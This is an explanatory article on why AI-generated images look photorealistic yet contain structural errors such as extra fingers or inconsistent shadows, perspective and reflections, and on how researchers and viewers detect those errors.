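# Why AI-generated images look realistic yet contain implausible details

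## How image generators work and what counts as an implausible detail

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. Nearly all current generators are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers that developers tune on existing images until the output resembles those images. Since about 2022, the best generated images have looked almost like photographs, but some still contain details that make no sense in the scene, such as an extra finger or a shadow that falls towards the lamp.

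An image generator can produce an open hand with creased skin, well-shaped nails and even lighting, but six fingers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) produced images like this under controlled conditions in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. They further trained a celebrity-portrait generator on 5,050 photographs of hands, each with exactly five fingers. At the slowest setting they tried, about 11 per cent of the generated hands were clear enough for the fingers to be counted and had the wrong number.

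Such a hand scores high on perceptual plausibility, which is how much an image looks like a real photograph when viewed for a normal length of time. It fails on structural correctness, which is whether the things depicted obey rules such as those for finger count, spelling and perspective. The sixth finger is an artefact, meaning a visible defect that the generation process introduced and the prompt did not ask for. A patch of smeared skin is also an artefact. The narrower term "structural hallucination" means a clear, well-rendered image that breaks a rule all the relevant training images obey. Usage varies somewhat, and *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the term to any failure to recover the correct form of an object, such as six-fingered hands and misaligned eyes.

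Applying the strict definition requires knowing what the training images contained. Fu and colleagues knew this because they assembled the photographs themselves. Outsiders rarely know it for a commercial generator trained on pictures from the web, so "structural error" is the safer term for those systems. It means a breach of structural correctness, whatever the training images contained.

### From noise to image

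Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing noise step by step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the method, describes two opposite processes. The first adds noise to real images by a fixed recipe, without any learning, and the second uses a neural network to remove noise.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the adding of noise the form that most later work uses:

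xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, written as a list of pixel values, and xₜ is the same image after t steps of noising. ε is a list of the same length, filled with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of xₜ is image and how much is noise. It is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ), where each β is the variance of the noise that one step adds.

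Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised β evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the image has a weight of about 0.95 in the mixture at step 100, and the noise has a weight of 0.32. At step 500, the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. By step 1,000, the image's weight has dropped to about 0.006, so the result is practically all noise.

During training, the program picks a training image, a step t and a sample of noise ε, and uses this recipe to mix the image with the noise. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε̂. Since the added noise is known, the program can measure the squared difference between ε and ε̂. It then adjusts the network slightly to reduce that difference and starts again with another image.

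The training task does not refer to hands or fingers. A perfect estimate would still rule out a sixth finger, because removing noise with it would reproduce the distribution of the training images, and Fu and colleagues' training images contained only five-fingered hands. Real networks only approximate this estimate, and their approximations have regular weaknesses. One is locality, the tendency to decide each part of an image from nearby pixels only.

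Theoretical work often describes the same task in terms of the score function of a distribution p, which is the gradient of its log probability, ∇ₓ log p(x). For a noisy image, the score gives the direction in which the pixels should change to make the image more probable. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, state that the estimated score equals −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ). The sign is negative because noise moves an image away from probable images, and the score points back towards them. A network that predicts noise therefore also estimates the score, up to a known scale.

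To make a new image, the program begins with pure noise at the last step and works backwards. With αₜ = 1 − βₜ, each step computes

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (1 − αₜ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ + σₜ · z

At each step, the sampler subtracts a small fraction of the estimated noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z of strength σₜ, except at the final step, where it adds none. Each step makes only a modest correction, which is far easier than producing a whole picture at once. Faster samplers get from noise to a finished image in 25 to 100 larger steps.

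Structural errors seem to arise at particular points in this sequence. *RODS* (2025), a study of how to detect and reduce such errors during sampling, compared the intermediate images for human and animal faces. Malformed faces often began to deviate in the middle stages. This evidence is suggestive at most, since it comes from looking at example sequences, but it fits the idea that a few steps settle the layout and the remaining steps render it, whether or not it is plausible.

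### Compression, prompts and guidance

Running a network a thousand times on every pixel takes a lot of computation, much of which goes to minor details. Ho and colleagues found that most of the information their models needed to describe an image exactly concerned details that people cannot perceive. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore split the work in two. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller code and then reconstructs the image from it, and then trained the diffusion model on the codes. To produce a picture, the diffusion model turns noise into a code, and the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs images, converts the code into pixels in a single pass.

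Rombach and colleagues tested compression factors from 1 to 32 along each side of the image. At a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, and a finger 16 pixels wide spans about two of them. Small structures therefore take up few positions in the grid, and the decoder has to fill in their surface detail.

The autoencoder is trained partly against a second network, which learns to distinguish restored patches from real ones. Rombach and colleagues include this adversarial training to enforce "local realism" and avoid blur. It probably contributes to the convincing skin of a malformed hand, since a patch of a sixth finger can look exactly like a patch of a fifth.

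The diffusion model and the decoder learn separately, and *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) attributes a loss of detail to this. To remedy this, the paper trained the diffusion model with a penalty based on the decoder's internal features. That improved FID, a score that compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, by 6 to 20 per cent.

A text encoder, a network that processes the prompt, turns the words into numbers the image generator can use. In Rombach and colleagues' design, these numbers form a sequence of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. At every position in the image code, the generator computes a weight for each vector and uses the weights to mix in information from the prompt, an operation called cross-attention. The word "hand" can therefore influence some regions strongly and others hardly at all. The weights are learned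 and vary by degree, and no separate component checks that a prompt asking for five objects produces five.

Left at that, a generator often follows the prompt only loosely. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. In the version that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the developers delete the prompt from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without it. During sampling the program combines the two estimates:

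ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(with prompt) − w · ε̂(without prompt)

At w = 0 the formula returns the ordinary estimate, and larger values of w exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) instead uses a scale γ that corresponds to 1 + w, so ordinary sampling has γ = 1. Under either convention, stronger guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

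Guidance moves an image towards what is typical of its prompt. Ho and Salimans derive it from an implicit classifier, which estimates how probable the prompt is given the image, and guidance changes the image to raise that probability. A hand with six fingers is still clearly a hand, so guidance towards "hand" does little to remove the extra finger.

Autoregressive generators follow another plan. They produce an image piece by piece in a fixed order, and the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

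p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) …

Each factor is the probability the network assigns to the next piece, given all the pieces so far. Early systems of this type generated pixels, while most later ones generate the codes of an autoencoder. OpenAI's GPT Image models, which succeeded the diffusion-based DALL-E 3 in March 2025, are autoregressive.

The difference affects whether a generator can correct structural mistakes, such as an extra finger. A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, so the finger can still disappear late in the process. A plain autoregressive generator uses the fingers it has already drawn as input for the next piece, which should help with counting, but it cannot erase an extra one later. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* lists the fixed drawing order and slow sampling as possible limits of the autoregressive approach.

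### Adversarial and fooling images

Researchers had already found the gap between surface features and whole objects in image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r, measured by its length, that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values still in the permitted range. The changes they found made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a series of pictures "ostrich" that it had previously labelled correctly. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and people could hardly see it.

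An image with a small change that alters a classifier's answer is called an adversarial image. The direction of the change matters more than its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51 per cent of the classifier's answers correct, while tailored changes of about 0.06 left none correct. Many of the altered images also misled networks with other designs or other training data, so the weakness was not specific to one network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) interprets these results as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that make a label correct.

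Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images without starting from a photograph. The algorithm mutates an image at random, keeps the result if the classifier's confidence in some label rises, and repeats. This produced fooling images, which are patterns that people find meaningless but a classifier labels with great confidence. For regular patterns evolved against AlexNet, the median confidence after 5,000 generations was 88 per cent, similar to that for natural photographs, and many patterns exceeded 99.99 per cent.

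People who know the label can often recognize features of the object in the image. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so nothing pushed it to produce the rest of the object.

One of their follow-up tests involved a flaw similar to the six-fingered hand. Many fooling images repeat the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and middle-sized features more than the global structure of objects. A network that had learned global structure well should be less confident that an image shows a fox if it contains many pairs of fox ears. The test shows that repeating a correct part can raise a network's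 confidence that the whole object is present, but it used a classifier from 2012 and cannot show why a present-day generator adds a finger.

Both weaknesses persist. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) presents single images that CLIP, a widely used network for matching pictures to text, rated as excellent matches for many unrelated prompts. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates how large a set of images a network confidently assigns to a class. For colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values, the images that a standard classifier assigned to one class with over 90 per cent confidence varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural pictures of that class. Across 18 networks, those that best withstood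 adversarial changes had smaller sets, but these were still far larger than the sets of natural pictures.

People also agree with one another much more than they agree with attack-resistant classifiers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each given conflicting labels by two of four such classifiers, and asked 60 people to choose between the labels. On the pictures where its label was one of the two, each classifier predicted a person's choice 49 to 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted it 85 to 87 per cent of the time. The pictures were a deliberately hard selection. Seventeen other classifiers, not used to make the pictures, averaged 67 per cent, compared with 81 per cent agreement between people.

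Defective generated images resemble these examples in that the person or program judging the image relies on only some of the features that matter. With the false baseball, a classifier responds to the stitching even though there is no ball. With the six-fingered hand, the image may be judged by a person who glances at the skin and nails, or by an automatic quality score.

Szegedy, Nguyen and their colleagues deliberately searched for images that would produce a wrong answer. Developers train an ordinary image generator to estimate noise or predict the next piece of an image, and errors such as a sixth finger are a by-product.

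Two components weaken this contrast slightly. The decoder of a latent diffusion model is trained to produce patches that another network classifies as real. An older form of guidance steered the image along the gradient of a separate classifier, which Ho and Salimans note can be interpreted as an adversarial attack on that classifier. They asked whether this method raised quality scores simply because those scores also depend on classifiers. Their own method uses no classifier gradient, so that interpretation does not apply to it, but it produced a similar trade-off between quality and variety.

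### Borderline cases

Blur and structural error are different faults, and one can fall while the other rises. Fu and colleagues measured them separately using two networks. One, trained on 2,500 generated images that people had annotated, decided whether a hand was clear enough for its fingers to be counted, and the other counted them. With a simple sampler and 25 steps, 18 per cent of hands were too blurred or deformed to count and 13 per cent had a wrong count. With a more accurate sampler and 50 steps, the share that couldn't be counted fell to 7 per cent, while the share with a wrong count rose to 16 per cent. Part of that rise occurred because more hands were clear enough to count. Among the countable hands alone, the share with a wrong count still rose slightly, from about 16 to 17 per cent.

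A hand with five clearly rendered fingers in an impossible arrangement is a hard case because counting the fingers doesn't reveal the error. The error is still structural, since the image is clear and the anatomy is wrong. *RODS* lists it as a separate category from extra fingers, missing fingers and abnormal palms. If the fingers blur together so that nobody can tell where one ends, the error is in the rendering, and the structure can't be judged.

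An image fails to follow the prompt when it doesn't match what the user asked for, even if everything in it is plausible. For example, a generator might return a blue cup when the user asked for a red one. Some people are born with six fingers on a hand, so a photograph of such a hand contains no error. If a prompt asks for a six-fingered hand, the generator should draw six fingers, and an image with only five fails to follow the prompt.

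If the prompt mentions only a hand, whether a sixth finger counts as an error depends on the generator's training data. Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as an image x with q(x) < ε, where q is the distribution of real data and ε is zero or vanishingly small. Under that definition, a six-fingered hand is not a hallucination if the real data include such hands. But a generator that gives six fingers to one hand in ten produces them far too often. Each image could be a photograph of a real person, so the error can be shown only by measuring the rate over many images.

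Intended surrealism is in principle the easiest to distinguish from artefacts, because an artefact is by definition something the user did not ask for. A melting clock is correct if the user wanted one. But a request for a style can imply rules that the prompt doesn't state. Illustrators conventionally give many cartoon characters four fingers on each hand, so a cartoon mouse with four fingers is correct, while the same hand in a photorealistic portrait of a person is a structural error. Some images need both kinds of hand, such as a photorealistic image of a person next to someone in a cartoon mouse costume, and each hand must be on the right body.

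## Which defects appear in images from released generators

Researchers look for defects in generated images in two main ways. Some inspect the images by eye and sort the errors into types. Others test whether the lines, shadows and reflections fit the geometry of a camera, which can expose errors that most people would overlook.

*Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (Borji, 2023) is an early catalogue of defects found by inspecting images. The images came from social media, stock libraries and DiffusionDB, a public collection of generated images with their prompts. The generators included DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Borji excluded images whose prompts had asked for something peculiar, then removed all images that had no defects.

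Borji's catalogue has five classes of defects. The body parts class includes merged fingers, third legs and glasses whose frames differ between left and right. The geometry class includes wavy tiles and aeroplanes with mismatched wings, and the physics class includes floating objects and mirrors that reflect the wrong scene. The semantics and logic class includes a man whose head and feet point in opposite directions. The text, noise and details class includes scrambled letters, furniture with the wrong number of legs and badly drawn crowds. Borji also says that generators often got clocks, chessboards, dice, keyboards and circuit boards wrong, and suggests that this is partly because these objects have many repeated parts.

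Borji noted that generators had already largely stopped producing the crossed eyes and misshapen pupils seen in earlier systems' images, and expected other clues to disappear too. Because the catalogue contains only flawed images, it shows which defects generators could produce in 2023 but not how often they did.

### Five kinds of defect

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) builds on Borji's classes but focuses on images that look realistic at first glance. The researchers made the images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, mainly for a large experiment with viewers in 2024. Four of them also marked the defects in 218 of the images, and other team members reviewed the labels.

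| Kind of defect | What it covers | Example | Share of the 218 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Objects that could not work, or that people use in impossible ways | A guitar with slack strings | 58.7% |
| Anatomical | Bodies and faces with unlikely parts or proportions | A woman with an abnormally long neck | 51.4% |
| Stylistic | Unnatural textures, or a look that changes within the picture | A woman with waxy skin | 39.0% |
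| Physical | Shadows, reflections or perspective that could not occur | Shadows that fall in different directions | 9.2% |
| Sociocultural | Scenes that are unlikely in their culture or period | Two Japanese businessmen hugging in a professional setting | 5.5% |

An image could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. They do not match an earlier passage in the same paper, where each of the three most common kinds of defect appears in nearly a third of the images.

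Functional defects include a backpack strap that merges into a denim jacket and a woman holding a sandwich sideways. Kamali and colleagues also put misspelled text in this category. Many functional defects occur away from the main subject, such as in a buckle or a shirt print, where viewers have less reason to look.

Stylistic defects, such as waxy skin or film-like lighting, make an image look less plausible without making its structure incorrect.

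The sociocultural category includes some content that users presumably asked for. For example, somebody presumably requested the scene in a Midjourney picture of Donald Trump being restrained, so the scene itself is not an artefact. A Firefly picture of Ukrainian servicemen has clearer defects. The men wear white shirts and hats that are not commonly part of the uniform, and the flags on their shirts do not match.

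These shares do not describe everyday output, because Kamali and colleagues annotated only images that viewers had classified correctly less than 80 per cent of the time. This excluded the most blatant errors. The shares also count only the errors that annotators noticed. The figure for physical errors is probably too low, since people easily overlook faults in shadows and perspective.

The team also noticed while making the images that each generator had its own weaknesses. Midjourney's glossy look was hard to remove, Firefly made people unnaturally cheerful, and Stable Diffusion had so much trouble with groups of people that portraits made up three quarters of its images in the study. These impressions come from many attempts and are not based on counts.

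### Why hands are hard

Malformed hands are usually attributed to four features of hands and the training data. Hands have many joints, so they can take many shapes. In photographs, fingers often hide one another or disappear behind an object, so a generator learns from many hands that show only three or four fingers. Hands also tend to be small in pictures of people, and captions rarely describe them. A caption may mention that a man is eating pizza, but hardly ever where his fingers are.

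Fu and colleagues' generator still drew hands with the wrong number of fingers after training on photographs that showed five-fingered hands as the main subject. This suggests that the error can occur without small hands or hidden fingers in the training images, though both may make it more frequent in a generator trained on pictures from the web. However, the generator had first been trained on celebrity portraits, some of which may have included partly hidden hands.

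Small size could plausibly cause defects in hands, at least in generators that work on compressed codes, because a narrow finger takes up very few positions in the code. Testing this would require varying the size of the hands while keeping everything else the same.

Borji found similar errors in teeth, keyboards and chessboards, which have many nearly identical parts but no joints, so joints cannot fully explain the errors either. A small patch from the middle of a row of teeth looks much the same however many teeth there are, and the same is true of fingers. This comparison supports repetition as a cause, but it rests on collected examples.

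The point about captions remains a conjecture because inspecting finished images cannot test it. A proper test would train two generators on the same photographs and describe the hands in only one set of captions.

### Testing perspective

*Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) applied methods from photo forensics, the study of whether images are authentic, to images from DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had released that year. One method uses vanishing points, the points in a picture where parallel lines, such as railway tracks, appear to meet.

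The rule follows from how a camera forms an image. Suppose a point lies X units to the right of the camera, Y units above it and Z units in front of it. A camera with focal length f records the point at the image position

(fX / Z, fY / Z)

Now follow a straight line that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). After s steps, the image position is

( f(X₀ + sa) / (Z₀ + sc), f(Y₀ + sb) / (Z₀ + sc) )

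As s grows, the starting point matters less, and the image position approaches (fa/c, fb/c). This limit depends only on the line's direction, so all lines with the same direction approach the same vanishing point. If c = 0, the lines do not recede from the camera and stay parallel in the picture.

For example, two rails might run straight ahead, both one unit below the camera, with one rail a unit to its left and the other a unit to its right. With a focal length of f = 1, points on the rails 2 units away appear in the image at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Points 20 units away appear at (−0.05, −0.05) and (0.05, −0.05), and both rails approach (0, 0) as the distance increases.

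To test a picture, an analyst marks at least three edges that should be parallel in the scene, such as the gaps between floor tiles. Two lines are not enough, because any two lines that are not parallel meet somewhere. Lines marked by hand never meet exactly, so the analyst computes the point v with the smallest total squared distance to all of them:

v = (Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ

Here pᵢ is any point on line i, and nᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to that line. If the lines miss v by a few pixels, the cause may be careless marking or slight lens distortion. Large misses suggest a scene that could not exist. The analyst can then add edges from another object that should be parallel to the same lines, such as a kitchen counter, and check whether they also converge at v.

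Farid's method allows for a counter that stands at an angle to the tiles. The vanishing points of all lines on a plane, and on planes parallel to it, lie on one straight line in the picture. For a floor, that line is the horizon. Two sets of tile gaps are enough to locate the horizon, and the counter's vanishing point must lie on it.

Farid generated 25 images of kitchens with tiled floors. In the examples he analysed in detail, the lines between the tiles met at their vanishing points to within a few pixels, but the edges of the counter converged at a different point that was not on the horizon. Farid found that in all 25 images, each surface was nearly correct by itself, but their perspectives did not match.

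### Testing shadows and reflections

The shadow test uses similar geometry. Light travels in straight lines, so the light source, a point on an object and the shadow of that point all lie on one line in the scene. A camera records straight lines as straight lines, apart from lens distortion. In the picture, the line from the shadow point through the object point must therefore pass through the image of the light source, which may lie far outside the frame. The test has four steps:

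1. Choose a point on an object that is easy to find in its shadow, such as the corner of a box.
2. Draw a line through the shadow point and the object point, and extend it beyond the edge of the picture.
3. Repeat this for other points, including points on other objects.
4. Check whether all the lines meet at a single point.

If the light is in front of the camera, the lines meet in the upper half of the image plane. If the light is behind the camera, they meet in the lower half, and the analyst has to extend them in the other direction, from the object through the shadow. If the light is directly above the camera, the lines are parallel. The test assumes one dominant light source, which is reasonable when each object casts a single shadow.

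Farid asked DALL·E 2 for three cubes on a pavement on a sunny day and tested 25 of the resulting images. None had shadows that a single light source could have produced. Most looked convincing at a glance, but a few had obvious errors, such as shadows that had shifted away from their cubes. The generator did respond to the weather in the prompt, since cubes on a cloudy day had no sharp shadows.

Reflections in a flat mirror allow a third test. Lines connecting points on an object to their mirror images are all perpendicular to the mirror, so they are parallel and must share a vanishing point. Farid generated 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur in front of a vanity mirror. In 22 of them, the reflection was obviously wrong without measurement. He measured two of the three more plausible reflections, and both failed the test. Farid suggests that mirrors are less common in the training images, but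 he did not test this.

In a companion study, *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) measured the light falling on spheres. A sphere's shading shows how much light arrives from each direction, which Farid summarised in nine numbers per sphere. The typical lighting on 50 generated garden spheres was similar to that on 50 photographed ones, with an R² of 0.80 (R² measures how closely two sets of numbers agree, with a maximum of 1). Spheres within the same generated picture should have identical lighting, but their agreement was weaker, with R² values between 0.54 and 0.69.

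This comparison is less convincing than the shadow test. The figure of 0.80 comes from comparing medians over many images, which removes much of the random variation, while the lower figures come from comparing individual spheres. Farid used only ten pictures for the second part and did not measure how well groups of spheres agree in real photographs. Differences in the spheres' colour could also explain some of the variation.

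### Geometry across many images

Farid's tests need a person to mark the lines, and they covered only one generator and a few kinds of scene. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the search and applied it to hundreds of thousands of images. They used software to help caption real indoor and outdoor photographs, then used the captions to prompt Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Kandinsky-v3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α.

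Fine pixel patterns unrelated to geometry can also reveal that an image is generated. To rule out these patterns as an explanation, Sarkar and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels, then focused on the test images that it was unsure about or got wrong.

Three more classifiers classified these images without using their pixels. One received only the straight lines that software had found, another received the outlines of objects and their shadows, and the third received an estimate of the direction of the perspective at each point. Sarkar and colleagues trained all three on photographs and Kandinsky images.

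They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random photograph. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 across the test sets. On indoor images where the pixel classifier was near chance, at 0.51, a classifier using only the lines scored 0.82. On similarly difficult outdoor images, a classifier using the perspective estimate scored 0.84.

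The classifiers also worked on generators they had not trained on, including SDXL, PixArt-α, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. DeepFloyd was the exception. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd images could recognise them, but it did poorly on images from other generators. Geometric peculiarities are therefore widespread but differ between generators.

A high AUC shows that generated images differ from photographs in their geometry, but a difference need not be an error. A generator might draw fewer shadows or more straight lines than photographs contain. Sarkar and colleagues found that such simple statistics distinguished the two better than chance but worse than the full classifiers did. They also mapped the regions that most influenced a classifier's decision, which in their examples include misdirected shadows, distorted shelves and the edges of ceilings. So real errors contribute to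 the result, though the AUC does not measure how many images contain one.

The shadow classifier often flagged different images from the other two, since a picture can have good perspective and bad shadows, or the reverse. Among about 19,600 indoor SDXL images for which the pixel classifier's result was uncertain, 54 per cent were flagged by all three geometric classifiers and only 2 per cent by none.

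Farid and Sarkar's team made different predictions about what would fix these defects, and neither tested them. Farid thought that full consistency might be just a matter of time, citing the gains in realism when Google enlarged its Parti generator from 350 million to 20 billion parameters. Sarkar and colleagues speculated that generators would need a different structure, not just more data, because correct perspective requires close coordination between distant parts of a picture.

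### Results on newer generators

Later results suggest that perspective has become good enough for most viewers without becoming exact. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), a comparison of six generators, people rated how well pictures of railway tracks, streets and libraries matched real perspective. FLUX.1 scored highest at 8.61, followed by Jimeng at 8.33, Midjourney at 8.05, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 at 7.50, and Ideogram 2.0 at 5.56. The accompanying text names Stable Diffusion 3 as the worst, which contradicts the ratings. These ratings are judgements by eye, and Farid's kitchens would probably also have scored well.

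*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) measured perspective errors in degrees, using 350 street scenes from three generators and marking where the edges of the buildings should have met. In the 50 images from FLUX.1-dev, 70 per cent of vanishing points were within 3 degrees of the intended direction, 88 per cent within 5 degrees and 98 per cent within 10. The figures for the 250 images from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 were lower, at 61, 77 and 91 per cent.

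Okumura and colleagues assembled these images to study perspective errors, so the figures are not a defect rate for either generator. The measurement is also lenient, because when the software found several vanishing points, it counted only the one closest to the target. The figures are more useful as a guide to the size of the errors, most of which are a few degrees. A viewer is unlikely to notice errors this small, but an architect who wanted to build a 3D model from the picture would.

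In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (October 2026) removed one object's shadow from each of 458 real photographs and had FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, an image-editing version of FLUX, put a shadow back. The instructions did not mention a direction, so the model had to infer it from the rest of the scene. According to three annotators, who did not know the purpose of each image, the shadow fell in the right direction in 85.9 per cent of the scenes.

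That is a good result for a generator without an explicit model of light, and it is close to the 85.7 per cent that people scored when naming the direction of a missing shadow. Still, about one shadow in seven pointed the wrong way. The task was also easier than Farid's, because the rest of each scene was a real photograph with consistent lighting and the shadow only had to fall in roughly the right direction. A shadow could pass and still fail the test with intersecting lines.

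None of these studies gives a defect rate for ordinary pictures from the generators of late 2026. Morita and colleagues tried OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's Gemini-3-pro-image, but only to add shadows to photographs. The evidence supports only a rough ranking of defects. Grossly wrong perspective was already uncommon in most leading generators by early 2025, and badly mismatched eyes had become rare even earlier. Small inconsistencies between distant parts of a scene lasted longer.

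The evidence on other defects is older. Images in Kamali and colleagues' 2024 experiment still had faulty mechanisms, hands that held objects in impossible ways, and errors in group scenes. The worst figures for mirrors, Farid's 22 obvious failures in 25 pictures, come from a 2022 generator. Newer systems have very probably improved on all of these defects, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Image size and automatic auditors

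Image size can matter as much as the choice of generator. In *One Small Step in Latent, One Giant Leap for Pixels*, Razin, Kazantsev and Makarov (2025) used SDXL to make 100 images at each of three sizes, with captions of real photographs as prompts. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, then checked the images for visible errors and sorted the errors into 17 types. It flagged none of the images at 1024 by 1024 pixels, 9 per cent at 2048 by 2048 and 19 per cent at 4096 by 4096.

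The most frequent labels were merged objects, incorrect anatomy and merged limbs. Flagged images usually had several problems. The 9 at the middle size received a total of 28 labels, and 8 of them contained merged objects. Razin and colleagues attribute the increase to developers training such generators mostly at moderate sizes. A 4096 by 4096 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 1024 by 1024 image, and the generator has had little training in arranging a scene over so large an area. The researchers recommend generating an image at about 1024 by 1024 pixels and then enlarging it, although any error in the small version can remain in the enlarged one.

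SDXL may still make mistakes at 1024 pixels, although the audit found none. Even with a perfect auditor, a count of 0 in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. Razin and colleagues also gave the generator a list of things to avoid, including "deformed" and "bad limbs", which may have prevented some errors. The auditor was probably far from perfect, and their account of the audit includes no check against human judgements.

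Vision-language models used to check images can miss shadows that are physically wrong. Morita and colleagues took real photographs and mirrored one object together with its shadow, leaving the background unchanged, so the shadow usually contradicted the light in the rest of the scene. They showed models the correct and altered versions side by side, in both orders, and asked which was physically correct. GPT-5 chose correctly 54.1 per cent of the time and Gemini-3.1-pro 63.0 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

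The models did no better when shown one image at a time, the usual format in an audit. GPT-5 judged the shadow consistent in 92 per cent of cases, whether or not it was, and its accuracy was 52.7 per cent. Morita and colleagues asked 19 openly available models to reason step by step, but this did not help.

The same openly available models were much better at detecting missing shadows, averaging 80 per cent. An automatic auditor may therefore flag a floating object with no shadow but miss a shadow that points towards the sun. In Razin and colleagues' audit, the auditor labelled no images at the smallest size as having inconsistent shadows, one at the middle size and two at the largest. Given Farid's results for DALL·E 2, a test with drawn lines would probably have found more, at least in scenes with strong sunlight. Razin and colleagues do not say which version of GPT their auditor was based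 on, so the results for GPT-5 may not apply to it, and the number of shadow errors it missed is unknown.

### Selection of images and prompts

The pictures people see online make generators look more reliable than they are, because users discard the bad ones. Suppose half of a generator's images contain an obvious error, and errors occur independently. If users made four images and published only the best, all four would be flawed 1 time in 16, so most published pictures would have no obvious error.

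Kamali and colleagues measured this effect. They had selected their 450 images from more than 3,000, and for Stable Diffusion had also used a procedure that redraws faulty hands and faces. Later they generated 482 new images from the prompts for 39 of the selected ones, and kept them all. Viewers found the originals more convincing than 84 per cent of the new images.

Researchers' choices can also make defects seem more common than they are in ordinary use. Borji kept only flawed images, and Farid chose prompts that call for tiled floors, sharp shadows and mirrors. Such prompts help test whether a generator can draw consistent shadows at all, but few users ask for scenes like three cubes on a pavement.

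The same generator can do much worse on a harder task. In a side experiment, Morita and colleagues had FLUX.1-Kontext-dev redraw shadows in a deliberately wrong direction on a white background, then pasted them into photographs. Annotators found only 98 of 1,374 results (7 per cent) free of visible artefacts, whereas the model succeeded 85.9 per cent of the time in ordinary scenes. Some of the gap may be due to the side experiment's standard, which was stricter than getting the direction right, and to faults caused by the pasting.

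Repeated attempts also help less with some prompts than others, so the four-image calculation is too optimistic for difficult scenes. Kamali and colleagues found that a prompt for a simple portrait of a woman on a university's staff repeatedly gave convincing images, while a prompt for a family photograph of an astronaut with her husband and two toddlers kept producing images that viewers easily recognised as generated.

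## How well people notice the defects

When people know that a picture may be fake, they recognise about three quarters of generated images that researchers selected for their realism, and somewhat fewer if they get only a glance. This result comes from a 2024 experiment by Kamali and colleagues, who collected 749,828 responses from 50,444 visitors to a public website. Visitors saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was a photograph or generated. The main phase used 149 photographs and 450 generated images.

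Visitors could look at the first five pictures for as long as they liked. After that, the website set a random time limit for each picture, so the differences in the table come from viewing time and not from careful people choosing to look longer.

| Viewing time | Correct answers on generated images | Generated images that fewer than half of viewers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
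| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | about 82% | 17% |

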